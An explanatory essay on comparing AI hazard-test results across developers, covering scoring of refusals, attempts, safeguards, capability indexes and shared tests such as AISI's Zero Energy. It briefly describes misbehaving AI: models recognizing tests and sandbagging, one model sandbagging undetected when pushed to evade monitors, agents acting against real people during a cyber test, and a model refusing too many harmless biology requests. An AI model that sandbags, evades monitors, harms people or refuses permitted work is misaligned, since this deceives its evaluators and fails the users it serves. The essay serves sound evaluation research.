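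The estimates of time saved also depend on people's opinions about what would have happened without the model. A randomized trial can measure this directly by comparing people who have access to AI with people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports such a trial with 153 novices working in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

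By then, leading models already outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory procedures and troubleshooting. The two findings are compatible because they concern different tasks. On a written test, an expert has already identified the problem and described it clearly. A novice in the laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, ask the model a useful question, recognize a good answer and carry it out by hand. Hong and colleagues noted that written tests do not measure whether novices can draw out a model's expertise or use it during long, complicated work.

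The trial was much larger than earlier hands-on studies, which had ten participants or fewer, but it could still have missed a moderate benefit. If half of the 153 participants had AI help and about half of the others succeeded at a task, the two groups' success rates would have to differ by about 16 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. The trial also used models more than a year older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Mythos 5.2, which may be much better at helping novices. The result is good evidence that a high written score need not mean much practical help, but weak evidence of how much current models can help.

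OpenAI accepts that laboratory evidence could override the results of its written tests. As a precaution, it treats GPT-6 Astra as High, but it says further laboratory studies might change this conclusion.

### Attempts, refusals and safeguards

A model's score also depends on elicitation, which covers the prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget that testers use to draw out its best performance. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound because better prompts, more training or longer runs might reveal abilities that its testers missed. Two companies can therefore give the same test to equally capable models and get different scores because one put more work into elicitation.

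The number of attempts has an especially large effect. In cybersecurity, OpenAI and Anthropic have both used ExploitBench, a test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI gives a model five attempts at each flaw and awards full credit if any of them succeeds completely. If a model has probability *p* of succeeding on one attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of full credit is

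$$1-(1-p)^5$$

A model that succeeds on 30 percent of single attempts would earn full credit on about 83 percent of flaws if it had five independent attempts at each and needed only one success. Someone who compared that 83 percent with another model's single-attempt score of 60 percent would rank the weaker model higher.

GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, but OpenAI thought the model's exposure to old flaws during training might have inflated the result. The company therefore built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended.

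Refusals complicate the scoring of biology tests because developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model may therefore refuse a question it could answer correctly. OpenAI reports two scores, one that counts refusals as wrong and one that counts them as correct. SecureBio leaves refused questions out. The results for GPT-6 Astra under all three rules are below, in percent. The middle column is calculated from OpenAI's two scores, assuming that refused questions earned no credit in the first.

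| Test | Refusals wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals correct | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8 | 60.2 | 63.1 | 31 |
| Published procedures | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.4 | 54 |
| Private procedures | 48.4 | 57.0 | 63.5 | 36.4 |
| Practical knowledge | 63.3 | 86.4 | 90.0 | 80 |

Whether the model passes OpenAI's threshold on the test of practical knowledge depends on the scoring rule. The scores are equivalent to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers on the 60 questions. Counting refusals as correct is cautious when judging danger, but it makes trends hard to interpret. A new version trained to refuse more often would score higher even with no more knowledge of biology. OpenAI attributed some of GPT-6 Astra's large gains mostly to increased refusals.

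The virology test also allows a rough comparison of two teams' results for the same model. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, which scored 57.8 percent with refusals left out. OpenAI's results imply 60.2 percent under the same rule, a difference of 2.4 points. OpenAI's refusal-adjusted score of 63.1 percent is 5.3 points above SecureBio's, but more than half of that apparent disagreement comes from the scoring rule. A single comparison cannot establish how well teams usually agree, especially on long agent tasks, where they have many more choices to make.

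Testers must also decide which safeguards to leave on. Developers usually train a public model to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges. For some tests, they use a "helpful-only" or "railfree" version without these protections.

SecureBio gave several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra a hazardous agent task and found that refusal rates depended heavily on the version tested. The railfree version never refused. An early version with the classifiers turned off refused 2.1 percent of requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Versions with every safeguard on also refused every request. All the versions used the same underlying model, so the refusal rates reflect its protections and not its knowledge of biology.

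Tests without safeguards estimate what a model can do, while tests with them estimate what a member of the public can get from it. Both are useful, but their scores are not interchangeable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company sells the same underlying model under two names. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. The two could pose different risks despite having the same underlying capabilities.

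Removing safeguards does not always raise a score. On one of OpenAI's protein tests, where 1 would be a perfect prediction, the helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary version 0.40. On a virus test, the helpful-only version scored slightly higher, 0.45 to 0.42. Readers therefore cannot correct for safeguards by adding a fixed number of points.

### Incentives to score low

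Schools usually benefit from high scores, but a high score on a hazard test can bring restrictions and extra costs for the developer. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, and its framework then required safeguards even for internal use. OpenAI encrypted copies of the model, monitored its work with tools and paused projects that did not meet the new rules.

Safeguards can also make a product less useful. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests Claude Fable 5 blocked by about 85 percent because the model had been refusing too many harmless ones. The model continued to block work that could be used for good or harm in fields such as virology and toxicology, so some legitimate researchers in those fields presumably still can't get help they need.

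Developers thus have a reason to choose tests on which their models do badly, put little effort into elicitation, or set thresholds high. California's districts would have had a reason to choose tests on which their students would do well, and neither group would need to falsify results.

Developers have an incentive to get low hazard scores, but the evidence does not show that it decides the results. OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers when judging biological danger, and it gave GPT-6 Astra the highest cybersecurity rating despite the drawbacks. Developers also want to sell capable models, and much of the knowledge that could help someone make a weapon is useful to ordinary biologists. Making a model worse at biology to get a low hazard score would make it worth less to biologists who might buy it.

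The incentive matters most where the developer's judgment decides the outcome. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 but reasonably asked what higher result would have changed the decision. Unless a company settles this before testing, outsiders cannot tell whether it would have applied the same standard to a less convenient result. The linking committee similarly advised developers of links to set their accuracy targets in advance.

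### Models that recognize tests

Researchers worried that students would not try hard on low-stakes school tests. A related problem arises if an AI model detects that it is being tested and responds differently than it would in ordinary use. Testers could then underestimate a dangerous ability or overestimate how safely the model behaves.

Recent models appear to recognize more often when they are being tested. OpenAI reported more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In its August risk report, Anthropic listed as a limitation of its assessment that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

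A model that recognizes a test will score lower only if it also performs below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without detection when testers pushed it to evade their monitors, but the experiment does not show that it did so in the biology tests. Mowshowitz was concerned about sandbagging in GPT-6.2 Astra's biology results, though more because of a general worry about the problem than because of the scores themselves.

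NAEP officials argued in their defense that low effort was roughly constant. This argument is weaker for AI models if newer models recognize tests more often than older ones, or if one company's models do so more often than another's. The effect could then change how the models rank, and repeating the test would not remove it.

### Threshold labels and achievement levels

Labels such as "High" and "CB-1" resemble NAEP's achievement levels in that each comes with a description of what a student or model can do. Unlike NAEP, AI developers have no shared cut scores, and a single company may combine the results of several tests without a fixed rule.

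OpenAI gives each of its established biology tests an "indicative threshold". For three of the four High tests, this is the 80th percentile of scores from a group of experts. For the three new Critical tests, OpenAI based its preliminary thresholds partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, somewhat like NAEP's use of panels of judges. With refusals counted as correct, GPT-6 Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four High tests and below it on all four Critical tests, so OpenAI rated it High.

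Anthropic relied more on whether particular weaknesses remained. It treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2 because the model had not improved on several failures that the company had considered disqualifying in an earlier model. These failures limited the model's ability to replace scarce human experts. A model could conceivably pass OpenAI's numerical thresholds and still have weaknesses that kept it below CB-2, or miss those thresholds without having such weaknesses.

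Developers can also use the same word to mean different things. At OpenAI, "Critical" is the higher of two thresholds. Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Level" as the general name for the main thresholds in its framework. A reader who treated the two as equivalent could make the same mistake as a parent who compared "proficient" on two commercial reading tests.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's descriptions match more closely. High and CB-1 concern known threats, and Critical and CB-2 concern new ones. In November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High but not Critical for biology, and Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Both companies therefore placed their newest models below the higher threshold, but models below it could still differ widely. One could barely help novices with a known threat, while another could fall just short of helping experts create a new one.

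## Whether results from different AI hazard tests can share a scale

The most direct way to link two school tests is to give both to the same students, and researchers could compare results from two hazard suites by running both on the same AI models. This is much easier with models than with students. A model does not get tired, and if testers start each test with a fresh copy, it cannot use anything from the first test to answer the second. Testers can also repeat a test many times to measure how much the score varies by chance, whereas a student would remember the questions.

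Testing AI models can be cheap, whereas the Anchor Test Study of eight reading tests cost the government more than $1 million. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has them carry out long simulated attacks on company networks. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, one such test cost about $85 in usage with an Anthropic model and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model.

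The main obstacle is access. Researchers need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model or a version without safeguards, and they need the private questions in each test suite. Published questions are easier to get, but later models may have been trained on them.

### Few models, many of them related

School researchers could test thousands of students, but a link between two hazard suites may have to rest on ten or twenty models. If analysts use regression to predict a new model's score on one suite from its score on another, the typical error is

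$$s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{z^2}{n-1}}$$

Here *n* is the number of models used to build the link, *s* is how far scores scatter around the prediction line, and *z* is how many standard deviations the new model is from the average of those models.

The scatter depends on how closely the two suites agree. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that the median correlation between models' rankings on two general-ability benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. If two hazard suites had a correlation of 0.79, *s* would be about 0.61 standard deviations. With 2,000 models, the 95 percent interval for one model's predicted score would extend about 1.2 standard deviations in each direction. With ten models, it would extend about 1.8 if the new model were two standard deviations above their average.

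New models will often be that far above average, because developers most need to judge models more capable than any before. The formula also assumes that the relationship between the suites stays the same beyond the range of the older models. Nobody can check this until some of the new models have been tested on both suites.

Related models add less information than their number suggests. A developer often builds several models from similar data and methods, so they tend to have the same strengths. Suppose 20 models come from five families of four, and their prediction errors have a correlation of 0.6 within a family. For estimating the average error, they are worth only about as much as seven unrelated models:

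$$\frac{20}{1+3\times0.6}\approx7$$

It is hard to check whether a link between AI hazard tests holds across subgroups of models. Linn and Kiplinger could compare links for thousands of boys and girls. For AI models, the most important subgroups are developers, because readers want to compare one company's model with another's, but each company has only a handful of recent models.

Links between school tests were least accurate for individual students, and decisions about AI hazards also concern one model at a time. Testers can reduce random error by running the model more often, but they cannot remove the error that arises when its particular strengths suit one test suite better than the other. A company deciding whether to release a single model also cannot average that error over a group of models.

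### Epoch AI's scale for general ability

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, adapted a method from educational testing called item response theory. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability, *C*, the benchmark's difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*:

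$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

| Model's capability | Expected score, slope 0.08 | Expected score, slope 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
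| 140 | 39 percent | 25 percent |
| 145 | 49 percent | 48 percent |
| 150 | 59 percent | 72 percent |

Models that have taken more than one benchmark link the benchmarks together. If one model has taken benchmarks 1 and 2, and another has taken 2 and 3, their scores on benchmark 2 show which is more capable, which helps to show whether benchmark 1 is harder than benchmark 3. A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values whose predicted scores best match the real ones. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary.

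Ho and colleagues had scores for 1,324 of the 6,802 possible combinations of model and benchmark, or about a fifth. Their equation fit well on benchmarks with plenty of data, explaining on average 71 percent of the variance in scores on those with more than 25 results and 81 percent on those with more than 40. Even at 81 percent, the typical error is about 0.44 standard deviations. The researchers fitted the equation to these same scores, so its predictions for new models would probably be worse.

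In a more independent check, they compared the scale with estimates of the longest software tasks each model can complete, measured by how long a person would need. They fitted a line to about 60 percent of the models and tested it on the rest. It explained 85 percent of the variance there, compared with a median of 62 percent for individual benchmarks. This is good evidence that the scale reflects something real about general ability, though it does not concern hazards.

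The method's largest limitation is that it assumes one number can describe a model. In the committee's terms, it calibrates 38 benchmarks as though they had a common framework, although they range from school mathematics to identifying places in photographs. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one with images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. The link therefore lacked subgroup stability across developers, and either company could come out ahead in a comparison, depending on the mix of benchmarks.

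Including people makes the problem more obvious. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* reports that most people score almost perfectly on some abstract puzzles and near chance on advanced science questions, while many models do the reverse. No single scale can reproduce both patterns, so the paper uses four skills instead. This is also a reason to be cautious about using human experts' scores to make thresholds on different hazard tests comparable.

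Leading models are harder to separate than the overall fit suggests. Ho and colleagues' top ten models were all within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly four months' progress at the rate they estimated. Their table of notable models ranged from 1.40 to 2.65. Correlations shrink when the models being compared are so similar. If *u* is the spread among those models divided by the spread in the whole sample, a correlation of *r* becomes

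$$\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

With a correlation of 0.79 in the whole sample and a *u* of 0.3, the correlation among the leading models is only about 0.36, so two suites could both rank this year's models as more capable than last year's but differ on which of this year's is best.

Epoch AI now publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 90 percent interval for most models. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Anthropic has its own version with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method, too few scores connect Anthropic's data with Epoch AI's for the values to be directly comparable. Even scales built with the same equation may therefore need to be linked before their values can be compared.

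### From general ability to hazards

A general scale would be useful for hazards if general ability predicted dangerous ability well. AISI attributes growing skill at cyberattacks partly to general improvements in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Epoch AI's correlation of 0.68 across categories also suggests that different abilities tend to improve together, but it was calculated from general benchmarks, not hazard tests.

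The exceptions may be the most dangerous cases. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that a highly specialized model can get a low general score despite being very capable in its field. Anyone who used the index to decide which models needed biology tests could overlook one trained mainly on biology.

Epoch AI therefore built a separate index for cybersecurity. In June 2026 it combined about fifteen benchmarks, including tests from OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90 percent interval 3 to 13 months) and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The index helped resolve a public disagreement about whether the two models were equally capable. Some people had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, and some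 of the benchmarks were too easy to show a difference between GPT-5.5 and the later version.

The tests had different scoring rules. AISI averaged success over single attempts, Anthropic counted a task as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded, and OpenAI allowed 12 attempts on one test and 16 on another. This doesn't necessarily distort the index if every model on a given test had the same number of attempts, because extra attempts make the test easier for all of them and the estimated difficulty falls to match.

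Epoch AI also had to estimate the highest possible score on some tests. The creators of one test thought only 60 to 70 percent of its tasks could be solved under the test's rules, so Epoch AI treated 65 percent as full marks. A raw score of 52 percent therefore became 80 percent. The index barely changed when Epoch AI tried other ceilings of 50 percent or more.

A suite taken by only one company's models poses a deeper problem. Suppose OpenAI's private suite happens to suit OpenAI's models, so that they do as well on it as other companies' models that are five points more capable. The fit will then rate the suite as five points easier than it is for other companies' models. It will describe OpenAI's results correctly but predict too high a score for a rival's model. The error would not show in the data, because no rival's model has taken the suite. The estimates of Taiwan's NAEP results had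 the same weakness.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a later version with 34 added cybersecurity benchmarks. Its documentation includes uncertainty intervals, but no test of whether the index predicts results left out of the fit or whether it predicts how much a model would help a real attacker. The intervals account for the limited number of scores, but not for an important skill that none of the benchmarks cover. The index is a plausible summary of published cyber results, but not yet a validated hazard scale. Epoch AI also describes indexes for mathematics and software engineering, but none for biology.

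AISI uses another possible common scale for cybersecurity, the time an expert would need to complete a task. Hours are easier to interpret than index points, but AISI calls them an inexact predictor because models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and they easily complete some that people find hard.

### Building better links

The best argument for statistical links is that they can use results from tests that developers already run. Hazard tests quickly become too easy, and a link lets researchers follow progress as new tests replace old ones. Developers can also keep their questions secret and share only scores. As the Stanford district estimates showed for schools, such links can be useful for studying broad patterns if researchers measure the links' errors.

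To measure the errors for hazard tests, researchers would need developers to let other companies' models be tested on their suites. Researchers could then build the link using all but one developer's models, check its predictions for that developer's models, and repeat this for each developer. This would show whether the link favored any developer. They could also estimate several skills separately, as in the four-axis index, but each extra skill requires more data and there are few models to provide it.

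Such a link could support statements about trends, for example whether the leading models' cyber skills were improving faster than before. It would be much weaker evidence that one model had crossed a threshold and another had not, because the intervals around individual models are wide and a link that worked for past models could fail for a new one with an unusual combination of skills. A companion article, Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describes the approach as an early attempt and calls for ways to test models under like-for-like conditions.

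### Giving every model the same test

If an outside organization gave every model the same complete test, nobody would need to link scores from different tests. Similarly, the second committee concluded in 1999 that a whole national test could provide a common measure if students took it under the same conditions everywhere. An outside tester would also have less reason than a developer to want a low hazard score.

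Some shared tests already exist. In one, run by the security company Irregular, models must complete a simulated cyberattack from beginning to end. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 completed 36.7 percent of runs, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark completed none. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that the companies' figures were comparable. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* later reported 59 percent for that OpenAI model. Readers can compare four companies' models on this test more directly than any index allows.

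AISI's newest test, Zero Energy, shows how much a shared test depends on shared conditions. AISI spent five months building the test, a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in during every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the totals as 12 of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

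However, Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. If all three models faced the same network, the mistake does not undermine the finding that the two newer ones did better. But it makes the results weaker evidence that either of them could break into a network without that mistake.

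The mistake will matter more when AISI tests other companies' models, as it expects to do. If AISI corrects the setup and a rival's model then fails, readers could not tell whether the model was less capable or the test had become harder. To find out, AISI would have to rerun the OpenAI models on the corrected network or test the rival's model on the original one. NAEP's reading assessment similarly kept its name between 1984 and 1986 while its conditions changed.

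AISI has already changed its test conditions for another reason. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents had acted against real people during a cyber test. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests, then restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These precautions were sensible, but a model tested with less internet access may score differently from one tested earlier. If the world relied on a single tester, such a pause could also leave new models without a result.

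Testers must also decide what counts as the same conditions. AISI explained that on one of its older network tests, some models had ten long runs, while others had 15 short runs and only five long ones. A model that fails all five long runs could still have a true success rate of up to about 45 percent. Testers can also equalize computing budgets either in dollars or in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. AISI's test of one model cost $85 and its test of another cost $1.19, though both used 100 million tokens. With an equal budget in dollars, the cheaper model could have used about 7 billion.

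Testing every model the same way can also put some at a disadvantage. AISI said its tests might slightly underestimate open models because it had not tuned those models for the tests. Testers might want to give every model the same prompts and tools for a fair comparison, but to find out how dangerous each model could be, they would want to give it whatever helps it most. A tester could report both results, but this would take more work, and the tester would still have to judge when to stop searching for better prompts.

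A single test also covers a limited set of skills and can quickly become too easy. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded every time, so their success rates no longer distinguish them, although their median times of 42.6 and 15.4 hours still do. Zero Energy had automated protection but no people responding to attacks, and Zorz noted that it was smaller and simpler than most real companies' networks. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

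Even so, a shared test is the best available method for comparing particular models on a particular skill. The Zero Energy mistake could also have happened in a developer's own test, and AISI's report let outsiders account for it.

### Keeping separate tests and standardizing the reports

Developers could instead keep their own suites but agree on how to run the tests and report the results. Nobody yet knows which tests best predict real harm, so there is a good case for trying several. If every company relied on the same test, they would all miss the same dangers. A company can also change its suite when it discovers a new threat, without waiting for its competitors to agree.

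*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. It has 28 criteria in six categories and includes examples of very good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist when they write a report, and outsiders can use it to judge one. McCaslin and colleagues thought existing reports often gave third parties too little information to assess the quality of the tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the standard to three reports that developers published in spring 2025, before the standard existed.

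The first version of STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, and its creators expected to update it. *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a joint effort by AISI and the EvalEval Coalition that concerns benchmarks more generally.

Epoch AI's cyber index shows why good reporting is useful. OpenAI had reported a change in how it ran one hacking test, so Epoch AI could keep the results from before and after the change separate. For another company's private test, Epoch AI could not confirm any details beyond the published chart and had to take the scores on trust.

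Reporting standards would have prevented some of the confusion over biology scores, such as whether to count refusals as correct. But two perfectly reported scores can still come from tests of different skills. Readers would know more about why the scores might differ, but not how much of the difference came from the models. Common reporting is therefore a poor substitute for a shared test for comparing two models. It is still worth adopting first, because it takes little effort and both linking and shared testing depend on it.

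### Two developers report 60 and 40 percent

If developer A reports that its model scored 60 percent on its cybersecurity suite, and developer B reports 40 percent on a different one, A's model is not necessarily more dangerous, because one model can get both scores. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 59 percent on simulated attacks and 39 percent on the "hard" part of another test. It scored only 30 percent on the "medium" part, so even the difficulty labels were a poor guide to how well it would do.

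Epoch AI's equation can show how much depends on the suites' difficulty. If a model scores a proportion *p*, its estimated capability is

$$C=D+\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose A's suite has a slope of 0.08 and B's has a slope of 0.21, like the two benchmarks in Epoch AI's example. A's model is then about 5 points above the difficulty of A's suite, and B's model is about 2 points below that of B's suite. A's model is about 7 points ahead if the suites are equally hard, but B's model is ahead if B's suite is more than about 7 points harder. On Epoch AI's scale, 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5, so a difference of 7 points between two suites would not be surprising.

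A reader who knows nothing about the suites' relative difficulty therefore learns little from the scores. Suppose the reader initially thinks either model could be ahead, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and either suite could be harder, with a standard deviation of 10. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, the scores raise the chance that A's model is more capable from 50 percent to about 62 percent. If good linking data showed that the suites were about equally hard, reducing the second standard deviation to 3 points, the chance would be about 98 percent.

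From the two scores alone, a reader may conclude that:

- A's model succeeded on about 60 percent of A's tasks, and B's model on about 40 percent of B's, under the conditions that each developer chose. If each suite has 50 tasks drawn at random from a larger set, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points.
- Each model passed or missed any threshold that its developer had set for that suite in advance.
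- Each model did better or worse than an earlier one from the same developer, if the earlier model took the same suite under the same conditions.

The reader cannot conclude from these scores that A's model is more capable or more dangerous than B's, or that it is one and a half times as good at anything. B's lower score also does not show that B's model is safe.

The most useful next step would be for each model to take the other developer's suite under the same conditions. These are three possible outcomes, all consistent with the original scores:

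| A's model on B's suite | B's model on A's suite | What the results would show |
|---|---|---|
| 55 percent | 45 percent | A's model is ahead on both suites |
| 25 percent | 75 percent | B's model is ahead on both suites |
| 25 percent | 45 percent | Each model is ahead on its own developer's suite |

In the third case, there is no single answer to which model is more capable. The reader would have to decide which suite better represents the danger, or whether each developer had unintentionally chosen tasks that suited its own model.

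Other data would support further conclusions:

- **The number of attempts, the computing budget, the safeguards and the treatment of refusals.** These would show whether the developers had tested the models in similar ways. If the developers also published the result of every attempt, readers could recalculate both scores under one rule.
- **Results for each task.** Experts could group the tasks by skill and find out whether one model was better at some steps of an attack and worse at others.
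- **Both suites' results for many other models, from several developers.** Analysts could then estimate the suites' relative difficulty and check whether the link favored any company.
- **Repeated runs by an outside tester.** These would show how much the scores vary by chance and whether either developer had missed a better way to use its model.
- **Trials in which people attempt realistic tasks with and without each model.** These would help show whether a higher score means more help for an attacker, which none of the other data can establish.
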